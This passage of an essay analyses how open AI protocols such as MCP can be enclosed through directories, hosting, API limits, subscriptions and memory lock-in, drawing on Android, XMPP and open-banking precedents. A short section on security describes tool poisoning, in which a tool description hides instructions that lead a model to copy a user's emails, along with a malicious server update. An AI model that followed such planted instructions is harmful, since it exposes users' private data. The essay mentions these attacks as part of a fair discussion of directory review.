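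Judged by these questions, MCP Apps looks much more like a successful experiment than capture. But the Core Maintainers still have the final say, so a small developer has less influence over the extension than the word "shared" suggests. ChatGPT's own functions are a mixed case. A developer can leave out the pop-up window without losing much, but an app built around files in the ChatGPT library would need substantial changes to run in Claude.

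### Why standards need extensions

A standard that forbids additions can stagnate, because nobody can try a feature with real users until a committee has agreed on it. MCP's maintainers use extensions partly as trials, since wide adoption by developers is evidence that an extension belongs in the core. Without such a trial, a feature can enter the core and then get little use, as happened with sampling, which the maintainers deprecated in July.

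Some additions to a standard are useful, including one of Microsoft's. In 1999 the company gave Internet Explorer 5 a function, later known as XMLHttpRequest, that let a web page fetch new data without reloading. Mozilla, Apple and Opera built compatible versions, and services such as Gmail came to rely on it. The World Wide Web Consortium didn't publish its first draft standard for it until 2006. If Microsoft had waited for a standard, web applications would probably have developed more slowly.

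XMLHttpRequest spread because other browser makers could copy it and because adding it didn't require Microsoft to remove anything from the existing web. Microsoft's faster way of calling Windows from Java could have been a similar improvement if Microsoft had also supported Sun's method. Developers could then have chosen between speed and portability, and the district court found no technical obstacle to supporting both.

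## How directories, hosting and defaults can enclose an open protocol

Anyone may copy Android's source code, change it and install it on a phone. Most manufacturers outside China still ship the version that Google approves, because their customers expect the Play Store, Google Maps and YouTube, and Google keeps those apps proprietary. MCP could develop in a similar way, because most people use the open protocol through assistants whose makers decide which servers to show.

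### Android's open core and Google's services

Google bought Android in 2005 and still publishes its core as open source. About 72% of the world's smartphones run some version of it, according to Asimov's Addendum's *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*. Over the years Google put more of the features apps need, such as maps, location and push notifications, into its own software, mainly Google Play Services. An app that relies on Play Services to show a map won't work properly on a phone without it, even if the phone runs a faithful copy of Android. A manufacturer that wants to do without Google therefore has to build replacements and persuade app developers to support them. Amazon tried this with a phone, but it sold poorly.

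Google's contracts made it even harder for manufacturers to leave. To get any of Google's apps, a manufacturer had to sign a Mobile Application Distribution Agreement, promising to preinstall all of them and make some of Google's services the default. In 2018 the European Commission found that Google had abused its dominant position by requiring manufacturers to preinstall its search app and the Chrome browser as a condition of licensing certain other apps. The Commission also objected to Google's "anti-fragmentation" agreements, which barred manufacturers that signed them from selling even one model with a version of Android that Google had not approved. A manufacturer that tried an alternative on one cheap phone risked losing the Play Store on all its others.

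The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the part of the decision on certain revenue-sharing agreements and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion, but upheld the main findings. Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026) reports that the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026 and rejected its argument that the restrictions were objectively justified. Google can't appeal again (Horne, 2026, *Google loses final fight over $4.7 billion Android antitrust fine*). By then the case had lasted eight years, and app developers had been building on Play Services for more than a decade.

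### How far MCP resembles Android

Asimov's Addendum, a newsletter, argues that Google's power over Android came from owning the apps and developer tools around it, and that the makers of AI assistants could gain similar power over MCP. For example, a few days before Anthropic gave the protocol away, it released features that help a model search through many tools. It added them to its own developer products, not to MCP. In the newsletter's view, Anthropic didn't mean to gain an advantage, but MCP could work better in some products than in others if companies keep making improvements this way.

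It raises a stronger concern about agents that run entirely on a model provider's servers. Developers used to run the agent in their own program, which passed tool calls and results back and forth, so they could switch to another company's model without changing much code. In March 2025 OpenAI released the Responses API, which moved this whole loop to OpenAI's servers. Google later released a similar service, and Anthropic can also run code and call MCP servers without using the developer's machine.

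OpenAI's own web search can now run close to the model, while a request to an outside MCP server has to travel further. If each round trip added a fifth of a second, a job with 20 tool calls would take four seconds longer. Developers may then prefer the provider's tools, and to leave that provider they would have to replace their agent system as well as the model.

The newsletter proposes that providers let developers run their own MCP servers in the same cloud as the agent. OpenAI now offers something close to this. According to its *Plugins in ChatGPT*, developers can host an MCP app on ChatGPT Sites, an OpenAI hosting service. This might shorten the network path between agent and server, but the developer would then depend on OpenAI for hosting too.

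An app built around ChatGPT's file library technically depends on OpenAI much as an Android app built around Play Services depends on Google. The comparison is weaker for contracts. Google's agreements stopped manufacturers from selling alternatives, but nothing in the published directory rules of OpenAI or Anthropic stops a developer from offering the same server to a competing assistant. People can also use both ChatGPT and Claude on the same day, whereas few people carry two phones.

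One of OpenAI's rules does affect what companies do outside ChatGPT. Its *Plugin guidelines* cover plugins, which are packages of tools and instructions that developers submit to ChatGPT's directory. Under these guidelines, a company may not offer a worse version of a feature in ChatGPT than on its own website, or charge extra for using a service through ChatGPT. This protects users today. But if OpenAI ever began charging a commission, sellers couldn't pass it on to ChatGPT users alone, so they would have to absorb it or raise their prices for everyone.

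### The open registry

Suppose a small bookshop writes an MCP server that searches its stock and takes orders. It can first list the server in the official MCP Registry, which launched as a preview in September 2025. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry* lists Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the server directory PulseMCP among the registry's backers.

The bookshop must prove that it controls the name it publishes under. It must show that it owns the domain example.com to use a name that begins with `com.example`, or log in to a GitHub account to use a name based on that account. If users need to install the server on their own computers, the software must come from a trusted public package registry and the bookshop must show that it controls the package, according to a copy of the rules hosted by Glama (2026). Others can therefore publish a similar server, but not under the bookshop's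 name.

The registry removes very little after that. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive" and limits removal to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. A known security flaw is not generally enough for removal, according to a summary by the vendor QVeris. The registry also leaves scanning the servers' code to others.

This makes sense because the registry mainly supplies data to other lists, which can add their own ratings and checks. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected 368,754 listings from 17 such marketplaces and found that they led to 124,267 separate projects, about three listings per project. The marketplaces' operators include individuals, start-ups, Baidu and Tencent. The count leaves out servers whose source code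 isn't public, but it shows that no single company controls the public lists.

But most people who use an assistant never look at these lists. They look inside the assistant, where being listed in the registry may not help. Anthropic tells developers that a server is discoverable in Claude only through Anthropic's own directory.

### The directories inside assistants

The table below compares the registry with the directories in Claude and ChatGPT, using the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for developers.

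| | MCP Registry | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may list a server | Anyone who controls its name and package | Anyone with a paid plan; on team plans, an account owner | Verified individuals and companies |
| Checks before listing | Ownership | Automatic scan | Automatic checks and human review |
| Listing fee | None | None, apart from the paid plan | None in the published guidelines |
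| Ranking | Left to other lists | By use | Categories such as Popular, with better placement for some plugins |
| Suggestions during a conversation | None | Possible for every listed server | Possible for plugins with strong use and satisfied users |

Claude's directory is the easier of the two to enter. If the bookshop's server passes the automatic scan, Anthropic normally lists it with a "Community" label, which means that nobody has reviewed it in depth. An automated process then selects servers that seem especially useful, and reviewers test each of their tools before giving them a "Verified" label. Verified servers get some extra functions, such as showing embedded websites inside Claude, but the bookshop can't apply for the label.

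Anthropic promises that listing will always be free and that no connector (its word for a listed server) will receive preferential review. But it allows rare exceptions to its standard terms for strategic partners. Ranking by use also favours servers that already have users, though new servers can still appear as suggestions.

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires developers to verify their identity, prove control of the server's domain, and supply a test account, a video, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should refuse. If OpenAI rejects the plugin, the developer can appeal by email.

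Approval doesn't guarantee that people will find an app. In a forum thread, *Approved ChatGPT App Not Showing in Apps Directory (Visible via Search Only)*, a developer reported that an approved app appeared in search but not under its category. A reply explained that category pages showed only a curated selection. In another thread, *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users*, a developer complained that the featured apps never changed. These are individual complaints, but they point to a real difficulty with OpenAI's policy of promoting plugins that have already done well, because a new plugin needs users before it can do well enough to be promoted.

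In November 2025, Microsoft released a preview of a Windows registry that lists the MCP servers on a computer so that AI agents there can find them (Microsoft, 2025). By default, Windows runs these servers in a separate environment with limited access to the user's files. A local server installed without a package identity, which tells Windows what app it belongs to, can't run in that environment, and Microsoft hides it from the registry unless the user turns on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors". The security company Origin notes that servers don't have to be registered to run on Windows, so an agent that keeps its own list can still use unregistered ones.

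The bookshop could also skip the directories and ask customers to add its server by its web address. In Claude, a link on the bookshop's website can fill in the form for them. Anthropic allows free users one such connection and requires an account owner or authorised manager to add the server for a business team. In ChatGPT, users must acknowledge a risk warning and can add the server only on the web. OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about who gets full access. *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* limits it to business and education plans, while *ChatGPT Developer mode* also includes two individual plans, Plus and Pro.

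Unlisted servers work largely the same way once someone has connected them, but Claude never suggests them. The directories therefore matter most to newcomers, such as an unknown bookshop that has no loyal customers to email a link to and relies on an assistant to mention it.

### Who hosts the servers

A small number of companies may also host a large share of servers. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to reach 179 remote servers listed in the official registry and on Smithery, a company that lists and hosts servers. Of the 76 that responded, 65 (85.5%) were behind Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites.

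This figure depends heavily on how Sohail chose the sample. Sohail included 150 servers from Smithery but only 29 from the registry, and all 56 Smithery servers that answered used Smithery's own domain. If all 56 were behind Cloudflare, as their shared domain suggests, then Cloudflare was in front of only nine of the other 20 that answered, or 45%.

Sohail also calculated a common measure of market concentration by adding the squares of the companies' shares. The result is 1 if one company has the whole market, and Sohail treats anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated. The full sample scored 0.74. On the same assumption, the 20 servers outside Smithery would score about 0.28, slightly above the threshold.

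The paper dates its measurements to June 2025, three months before the registry opened, so at least some of them must have been made later. The registry listed 29 remote servers when Sohail measured it. By November 2026 it had almost 65,000 entries of all kinds, and companies run many other servers privately. A sample this small and this old can't show how concentrated hosting is now.

Even if the 85% figure were reliable, it would mostly indicate a risk of outages. Cloudflare's network failure in November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT, X and many smaller sites. But Cloudflare can't decide what goes into MCP, and a bookshop that owns its domain can move to another network and keep its address, so its customers wouldn't have to do anything.

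A bookshop that uses an address on Smithery's domain can't keep the address if it leaves Smithery. Anthropic explains that Claude users who have already connected would have to remove the server and add it again at the new address. For a plugin in ChatGPT's directory, the developer would have to ask OpenAI to change the address. Leaving a company that owns the server's address can therefore be harder than leaving one that only carries its traffic.

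Smithery also handles logins for the servers it hosts. Sohail found that 53 of Smithery's 56 servers required authentication before showing their tools, compared with 10 of the 20 servers elsewhere. Smithery's default settings probably explain much of the difference, though developers who care more about security may also be more likely to choose Smithery. A shared login saves developers from building their own, which is easy to get wrong, but users then have to go through Smithery's permission system to reach any of those servers.

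### Which restrictions security can justify

Directory operators have good reasons to review servers before showing them to millions of people. An attacker can hide instructions for the language model in a tool's description, which security researchers call tool poisoning. For example, the description of a weather tool might include an instruction to read the user's recent emails and copy them into the location field, and the user might see only a weather report.

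A server can also become malicious after people have begun to trust it. In September 2025 the developer of an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark released an update that secretly sent copies of users' emails to an outside address. The previous 15 versions had not done this.

Repeated checks help with some of these attacks. OpenAI scans listed servers every day and holds back tool changes until they pass. For servers that businesses add themselves, ChatGPT keeps using the approved version of the tools until an administrator accepts an update. Anthropic warns users that tools can change after review and that even its Verified label isn't a security audit. But a scan of tool descriptions probably wouldn't have caught the Postmark update, because the developer only needed to change what the server did with each email.

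A restriction on who may publish would have kept that server out. OpenAI doesn't approve plugins that mainly act as unofficial connectors to another company's service, and Anthropic requires most developers to own or control the services their software connects to. These rules address a real risk, but they also exclude honest developers. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools for sending email through Gmail, made by various organisations and individuals. Under a strict ban on unofficial connectors, Google could decide whether an assistant's directory had any Gmail tool at all, much as a company can by refusing access to its data. Tang and colleagues also found that, among tools that did the same job, security warnings were often concentrated in only some of them. Reviewers could therefore in principle reject the risky tools and keep the rest, though this would take more work than a ban.

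Other restrictions have much less to do with security. OpenAI says plugins should do something that its products don't already do. A better web search might fail this test, even though it would be no more dangerous than a plugin for something ChatGPT can't do. Of all the rules in these directories, this one comes closest to Google's treatment of competing search apps and browsers, because it lets the platform's owner keep alternatives to its own tools away from users.

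OpenAI also lets plugins sell physical goods but not digital ones, for now. The bookshop could sell paperbacks through ChatGPT but not e-books. Fraud is possible with either, so preventing it can't explain the difference. Anthropic normally excludes tools whose main purpose is to generate images, video or audio with AI. This may prevent some abuse, but it also excludes a tool that makes harmless birthday cards.

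Both companies restrict software that transfers money, which is easier to defend because a mistaken payment can be hard to reverse. OpenAI's guidelines also prohibit plugins that carry out investment trades. Yet OpenAI advises users of the plugin from Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, on what to do when a trade is pending, so it has apparently made an exception. It may have good reasons to trust a large exchange, but a smaller one can't learn from the guidelines how to qualify.

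Anthropic's Community label is a less restrictive way to deal with uncertain safety, because it warns users and leaves the choice to them. Security is also a good reason for Claude not to suggest servers that nobody at Anthropic has checked, but it doesn't help decide which of two safe bookshops should appear first.

Independent reviewers could give users an alternative to the companies' own checks, but they often can't see the tools they would need to review. In Sohail's sample, 63 of the 76 servers required a login before showing their tools. Anthropic and OpenAI can log in because they require developers to provide test accounts. An independent directory would have to persuade each developer to provide one.

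Sohail suggests a public, digitally signed log of every server's tool descriptions, which anyone could check without an account. The log would make it easier to find hidden instructions and sudden changes to a tool. It would not have exposed the Postmark server, whose harmful behaviour was in its code.

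## How firms can refuse access behind an open protocol

A protocol specifies how to make a request, but it can't require anyone to grant it. On the web, a server may answer a correctly formed request with the code 403, "Forbidden", and MCP servers on the internet use the same code to refuse callers without sufficient permission. A company that doesn't want to serve another company's assistant can therefore refuse it and still comply with MCP.

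A company can also withhold information by leaving it out of its service's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the service accepts from outside programs. Many MCP servers are built on such APIs, and O'Reilly's *Protocols and Power* (Strauss et al.) points out that MCP can then reach only what the API exposes. If a project-planning service lets outside programs read tasks but not comments, no assistant can use MCP to summarise the comments.

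The essay describes two risks for developers. A service may close its API or make it much worse, as Reddit, Twitter and Meta did. It may also keep the API open but withhold the most useful information. Meta, for example, personalises its own chatbot with a person's Facebook and Instagram history but gives other developers no way to fetch the full profile.

### Google Talk and XMPP

XMPP, originally called Jabber, is an open protocol that lets people with accounts at different providers exchange instant messages, much as they exchange email. Suppose Ana has an account at a small provider and sends a message to Ben, who uses Gmail's chat. Ana's server finds Google's server, connects to it and passes on the message. Engineers call this federation.

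Google adopted XMPP when it launched Google Talk in August 2005. In January 2006 it let other providers' servers connect to its own, so users of even the smallest XMPP provider could talk to anyone on Google Talk. In May 2013 Google introduced a replacement, Hangouts, which did not connect to other providers' servers. As Google's users moved to Hangouts, people on other servers could no longer reach them. Those people could still use XMPP, change the software or run their own servers, but none of this would let them message someone on Hangouts.

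The old service, Google Talk, kept federating for a while, but Google's servers didn't encrypt their connections to other servers, so many of those connections failed after XMPP operators began to require encryption in May 2014. Google retired Talk in Gmail in 2017. In 2022 it also stopped supporting third-party chat programs, such as Pidgin, that people had used to sign in to their Google accounts.

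Google complained that other large companies had not opened their networks in return. At its developer conference in May 2013, Larry Page, then its chief executive, said Microsoft had connected its users to Google's chat without letting Google connect its users to Microsoft's. Spam was also a problem, and earlier that year Google had blocked many invitations from outside servers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the change meant users could no longer freely choose a chat provider and still reach their friends.

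People still disagree about whether Google caused XMPP's decline. The developer Lionel Dricot argued in a 2023 essay that it did. He wrote that XMPP developers had to work around faults in Google's software because Google was so much larger than the other providers. By his account, when Google left, most of its users hardly noticed because their friends used Google too, while people elsewhere lost many of their contacts. The model of degraded interconnection predicts this imbalance when one network is much larger than the rest.

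Google's withdrawal cut outside users off from their contacts, but it was probably only one of several reasons why XMPP never became as universal as email. Before Google joined, XMPP's users were mostly technical people. The protocol was designed for computers with a steady connection, and on early smartphones it could drain the battery or lose messages when the signal dropped. Developers wrote extensions to fix this, but not every program supported them. WhatsApp built its service on a modified version of XMPP, never federated with anyone, and had hundreds of millions of users by the end of 2013. The technology could evidently work on phones, and most people didn't insist on federation.

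### Slack's limits on bulk use

Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, restricted its API in 2025 without closing it. On 29 May it changed its terms to forbid outside developers from copying messages in bulk or using them to train language models. It also limited commercial apps sold outside its marketplace to one request a minute for a channel's history, with at most 15 messages per request. An app that a customer builds for its own use can make at least 50 requests a minute, for about 1,000 messages each. At those rates, the customer's app could read a million messages in 20 minutes, while the outside vendor's would need 46 days. The limits applied immediately to new apps and installations, but Slack gave existing installations more time.

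Glean, one of the companies affected, sells a search tool for businesses. It copies information from a customer's services into one index, so an employee can search Slack messages, documents and emails together. Slack instead offers a search interface that lets an outside app send a query and get back relevant messages, but not keep them. With this interface, Slack decides which messages are relevant, and Glean can't analyse the whole collection in advance.

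Salesforce said the change was a way to handle customers' data carefully now that AI systems use so much of it. Attackers could steal a second copy of a company's messages, and that copy may still contain messages deleted from Slack. Glean told its customers that the change would hamper their use of their own data with their chosen AI system. O'Reilly notes that Salesforce, Atlassian and Notion all limited Glean's access while launching products that competed with it.

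The security concern is real, but customers who have reviewed Glean's security and trust it still can't waive the limits, so the policy looks at least partly commercial. Slack has since released its own MCP server, which accepts only apps from its marketplace and apps that customers have built for their own use. A start-up outside the marketplace can therefore support MCP fully and still be unable to connect its assistant to Slack's server.

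### Amazon and the shopping agents

An agent can sometimes use a website as a person would, instead of using an API. The AI search company Perplexity built such an agent, the Assistant, into its web browser Comet in 2025. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how the Assistant works. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for the next step, and the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

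Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in this string, which made it harder for Amazon to block the Assistant.

In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused it of concealing its agent's activity and argued that this put customers' private data at risk. In a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity objected that Amazon cared more about showing people ads and sponsored results. In a public statement the same day, Amazon compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which are expected to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, and complained that Comet gave customers a worse shopping experience. Amazon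 sells ads and has its own shopping agents, so it had more than one commercial reason to keep Perplexity's agent out.

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable up to a point, because Amazon needs to know which company's software was involved if an agent orders the wrong item or exposes a password. But identification also makes agents easy to block, and Amazon wanted the right to block them too. The restaurant comparison is imperfect because Comet's users are already Amazon's customers and buy through their own accounts.

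Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge sided with Amazon and issued an injunction. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) summarises the judge's reasoning that an agent may break these laws by entering an account against the website owner's wishes, even with the user's permission. The appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case, then cancelled the injunction on 4 August.

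The appeals court reasoned that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant as a tool. Smith added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the laws. The judges found the evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. On 10 September the court turned down a further request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

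The ruling covers only two computer-access laws and the facts then before the court, and it expressly leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon soon turned to those terms. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the company filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

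Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objected on security, privacy and transparency grounds (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see people's passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

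Perplexity's win in August therefore did not guarantee its users access to Amazon through the Assistant. The court refused to treat the Assistant's access as hacking, but it did not order Amazon to serve the Assistant. Any duty to serve it would have to come from another source, such as competition law.

### Which programs may use a subscription

AI companies that want their assistants to reach other firms' services also restrict who can use their own. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a coding application, had to its Claude models. At the time, OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. O'Reilly treats the episode as an early sign that model developers may resist interoperability when it strengthens a competitor. Anthropic restored access after the sale to OpenAI fell through.

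A dispute over subscriptions affected users more directly. Anthropic sells Claude for a flat monthly fee in its own applications, including the coding agent Claude Code. Developers can also pay per use through an API, which costs heavy users far more. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, let people log in with their Claude subscriptions by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. Anthropic blocked this in January 2026, saying that such tools broke its terms and produced unusual traffic, which made it hard to help users when something went wrong.

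In April Anthropic went further and excluded OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and similar programs from its subscriptions. Subscribers could still use these programs with Claude, but had to pay extra. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said Anthropic had not designed the subscriptions for the way these tools use its models.

If ten people each pay a company $20 a month and each costs $10 to serve, the company takes in $200 and spends $100. If one of them then connects an agent that works all night and costs $150 to serve, spending rises to $240 and the company loses $40.

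Critics called the restrictions hostile to customers, who had paid for a certain amount of use and wanted to choose the program themselves. Anthropic already limited usage on its subscriptions and could have applied the same limits to every program. Claude Code reuses earlier computation more efficiently than many outside tools, so the same work can cost Anthropic less to serve. This partly answers the criticism, because it would justify counting an outside tool's use at a higher rate, but not necessarily excluding the tool from the subscription.

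Google also restricted some accounts in February 2026 after people used OpenClaw with subscriptions meant for its coding tool Antigravity. OpenAI, by contrast, let subscribers use its coding models in OpenCode. Companies in the same business could evidently choose differently, although OpenAI may have been more willing to lose money to attract developers.

None of these restrictions changes MCP. OpenCode can still connect to the same MCP servers as Claude Code, but its users may have to pay much more for the model that uses those servers.

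### Memory that stays with one assistant

Even when every service accepts every assistant, a person may hesitate to switch because their old assistant has more information about them. A 2025 O'Reilly essay uses "context" to mean the information that lets an AI system tailor its work to a user and a task, such as preferences, project files and past conversations. ChatGPT, for instance, can record that a user has a child and use this in later answers. When the essay appeared, OpenAI gave other developers no API for reading these memories, even with the user's consent.

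Strauss and colleagues expect context to matter more as competing models become similar. People use a useful assistant more, which gives it more context and makes it more useful still. A new competitor with an equally good model may therefore give worse answers for the first few months. The essay also contains some evidence against this. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, reached over $100 million in annual revenue within 18 months while competing with companies that had far more user data. A clearly better product can apparently overcome the advantage of accumulated context, at least among programmers, whose most important context is in files they already control.

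### The proposal for guaranteed access

The essay proposes three changes. First, major platforms would have to give approved developers free API access to a user's contextual data, with the user's consent. This rule would initially apply to the largest AI companies and the platforms that the European Union already designates as "gatekeepers". Second, users could move an assistant's memory from one application to another. Third, companies would face limits on how they use the data. They could recommend a restaurant based on the fact that someone is vegetarian, but not exploit a therapy-like conversation to sell something. Users could correct or delete their profiles, and sensitive questions would stay out of long-term memory unless the user chose otherwise.

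Open banking is the model for guaranteed access. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires banks to let licensed financial companies read a customer's core account data in real time, free of charge, if the customer agrees. The developer of a budgeting app must first show that it meets security and data standards, but can then combine a customer's accounts from several banks without negotiating with each one.

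Bank records are much easier to share than an assistant's memory. A payment has an amount, a date and a recipient, and every bank records roughly the same things. AI context may include code, conversations and guesses about what a person likes. O'Reilly acknowledges that regulators and companies would have to define "core user context" before they could require anyone to share it. A conversation can also contain other people's secrets, and a user's consent doesn't cover those people.

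The American version of open banking relies more on a shared technical standard, FDX, which defines secure ways to exchange financial data. The essay cites FDX as evidence that companies can build strong security into such a standard. But a technical standard doesn't determine the price of access. In 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, demanded fees from companies that collect customers' data for financial apps, and several agreed to pay. An AI company that had to open its memory through a standard API could also charge for access unless the rule required free access, as the essay proposes.

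### The Interoperable Context letter

In December 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the workplace software company Notion made a much milder commitment in an open letter, Interoperable Context (2026). They promise to support standards that let people share information across the AI tools they choose. Their examples include a knowledge base that several agents can use, instructions and skills that work in any agent, and documents that one agent creates and another can edit. They name MCP, AGENTS.md and Agent Skills as standards that already help with this.

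The letter exempts much of what the O'Reilly essay argues should be open. It says that users and platforms "may reasonably expect" conversation histories, memories and personalisation to stay private within one agent or platform. But its opening paragraphs describe context as people's habits and preferences, the sources they trust and their idea of a good email. An assistant learns many of these things from conversations and stores them in its memory.

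Privacy is a good reason not to send a user's memories to another company without consent. The O'Reilly proposal would require consent, and privacy is a weaker reason to refuse a transfer the user has asked for. The main difference between the two texts is therefore that the proposal would let the user have the memories sent elsewhere, while the letter leaves room for the platform to refuse. The letter's separate exception for proprietary information about models and systems is easier to justify, since a summary of a user's preferences might reveal something about how a company's software produces it.

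The letter sets no deadlines and provides no way to check whether a company has kept its promise. Its four collaborators don't include Anthropic or Google, but they do include Notion, one of the companies the O'Reilly essay criticised for limiting Glean's access. The promise to support shared formats doesn't clearly commit Notion to letting a competitor use them to read Notion customers' data.

### What a person can take to another assistant

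A wedding planner who switches to Claude after two years of using ChatGPT can take most documents and written instructions, but much less of what ChatGPT has learned in that time.

| What the planner has in ChatGPT | What happens in Claude |
|---|---|
| Contracts, price lists and other documents | The planner can upload copies or connect the service that stores them |
| Written instructions and Agent Skills | Usually reusable, with changes where they depend on ChatGPT's own tools |
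| Connections to a calendar and email through MCP | The planner has to log in again, and each service must accept Claude |
| Saved memories, such as a preferred florist | The planner can copy them as text |
| Past conversations | The planner can download an archive, but Claude doesn't treat it as its own history |
| Patterns that ChatGPT has inferred from past conversations | Mostly lost, unless ChatGPT can describe them in words |
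| Apps that use functions specific to ChatGPT | They stay behind unless their developers adapt them |

The commitments in Interoperable Context would mainly help with documents, instructions and skills, which are already the easiest to move. The O'Reilly proposal would also cover memories and perhaps conversations, depending on how regulators defined core user context.

Since March 2026, Anthropic has offered a prompt that partly works around this. The prompt asks another assistant to list everything it remembers about the user, who then pastes the answer into Claude. This may be enough for a few dozen facts. But the planner has to rely on ChatGPT to give a complete answer, and ChatGPT may leave out habits it follows but has no saved memory of, such as keeping emails to nervous couples short.

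A copied memory also goes out of date. If the planner keeps using both assistants and tells ChatGPT in May that the preferred florist has closed, Claude will keep recommending that florist until the planner corrects it too. Keeping the two memories in sync automatically would require continuing API access. The O'Reilly essay calls for this access, but the letter lets a platform refuse it.

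## Whether the right to copy or fork a protocol protects its users

People who complain about who controls an open project are usually told that they can fork it, meaning copy it and develop the copy separately. If Anthropic's maintainers began to favour Claude, for example, other companies could copy MCP's specification the same day and publish their own next version. The law would mostly allow this, but the companies would still have to persuade the makers of assistants and the developers of servers to use their version.

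### What MCP's licence covers

MCP began under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell software but doesn't mention patents. In January 2026, the month after the transfer to the AAIF, the project started moving to the Apache License 2.0. According to a project notice quoted in koic's *MCPがApache 2.0へのライセンス移行を開始した*, the new licence covers all new code and specification text, as well as older contributions whose authors have agreed to the change.

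Apache 2.0 also lets anyone copy, change and sell the work without paying a fee, and nobody can withdraw that permission for a version already published. If the terms of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) got worse, its existing versions would therefore stay free. Contributors keep the copyright in what they write. MCP's governance rules let the Core Maintainers make exceptions to the licence, but only for other open licences.

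The licence also covers patents. If a company writes the section of MCP on resuming an interrupted tool call and owns a patent on the method, contributing the text gives everyone who uses MCP a free licence to that patent. Anyone who sues, claiming that MCP itself infringes a patent, loses the patent licences they received.

However, this grant doesn't bind a patent owner who never contributed to MCP, and it doesn't cover a contributor's other patents if a fork adds features that infringe them. It also applies to the licensed "Work", so a programmer who writes a client from scratch may have a weaker claim to its protection than one who adapts the official code. Some standards groups avoid that doubt by promising patent rights for any implementation of the specification. Contributions still under the MIT licence come with no explicit patent grant.

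Apache 2.0 does not license the project's name either. The Linux Foundation holds the MCP trademark, so a fork would need a new name, though its developers could truthfully say that it works with MCP. A fork can survive a change of name. The creators of Presto, a program for querying large collections of data, left Facebook's version after a dispute over governance and started a fork in January 2019. Facebook gave the Presto name to the Linux Foundation that year, and in December 2020 the fork had to change its name to Trino. Dmitrenko (2026) records in *Why Memory Components Fail* that the community moved to the renamed project.

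### Copying an interface without a licence

Companies sometimes copy an interface without a license, as Google did when it built Android. Google copied about 11,500 lines of "declaring code" from Java so that programmers could use the commands they already knew. A declaration gives a command's name and the inputs it takes. For a command that finds the larger of two numbers, the declaration might be `max(a, b)`, and separate implementing code does the comparison. Google wrote its own implementing code.

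Oracle, which had bought Java's owner, Sun, sued Google in 2010 over its copying of Java interface code. In April 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled six to two in *Google v. Oracle* that the copying was fair use, an exception to copyright. Google had copied 0.4% of the interface code, and the majority stressed that it had taken only what programmers needed to apply their skills to a new kind of product.

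The court didn't decide whether copyright covers declarations, so a company that copies an interface to make a cheaper version of the same product can't be sure of the same result. The ruling applies only in the United States and doesn't deal with patents or trademarks. In the European Union, the Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that copyright doesn't protect what a program does, its programming language or the format of its data files.

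Developers who use MCP hardly need either ruling, because its licence gives them permission to copy it. The rulings matter more when a company builds an interface for its own customers and competitors later copy it.

### OpenAI's interface

OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, released in 2023, became a de facto standard in this way. A program sends it the name of a model and a list of messages, each labelled with its author's role, and receives the model's answer. So much software used this format that other suppliers of language models began to accept it. A developer could often switch suppliers by changing a web address, an access key and the name of the model.

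No shared group governed the copies. In *Agentic AI Foundation*, Willison (2025) described dozens of slightly incompatible implementations of a "not-quite-specification" and asked for a written specification with compliance tests.

OpenAI can change its own interface without consulting the suppliers who copied it. The suppliers' services keep running, but applications written for the new version may fail on them. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 models replaced `max_tokens`, the field that limits the length of an answer, with `max_completion_tokens`. A supplier that hadn't added the new field might reject a request that used it, or ignore the field and return an answer of any length. The developer then had to write separate code for that supplier or wait for it to add the field.

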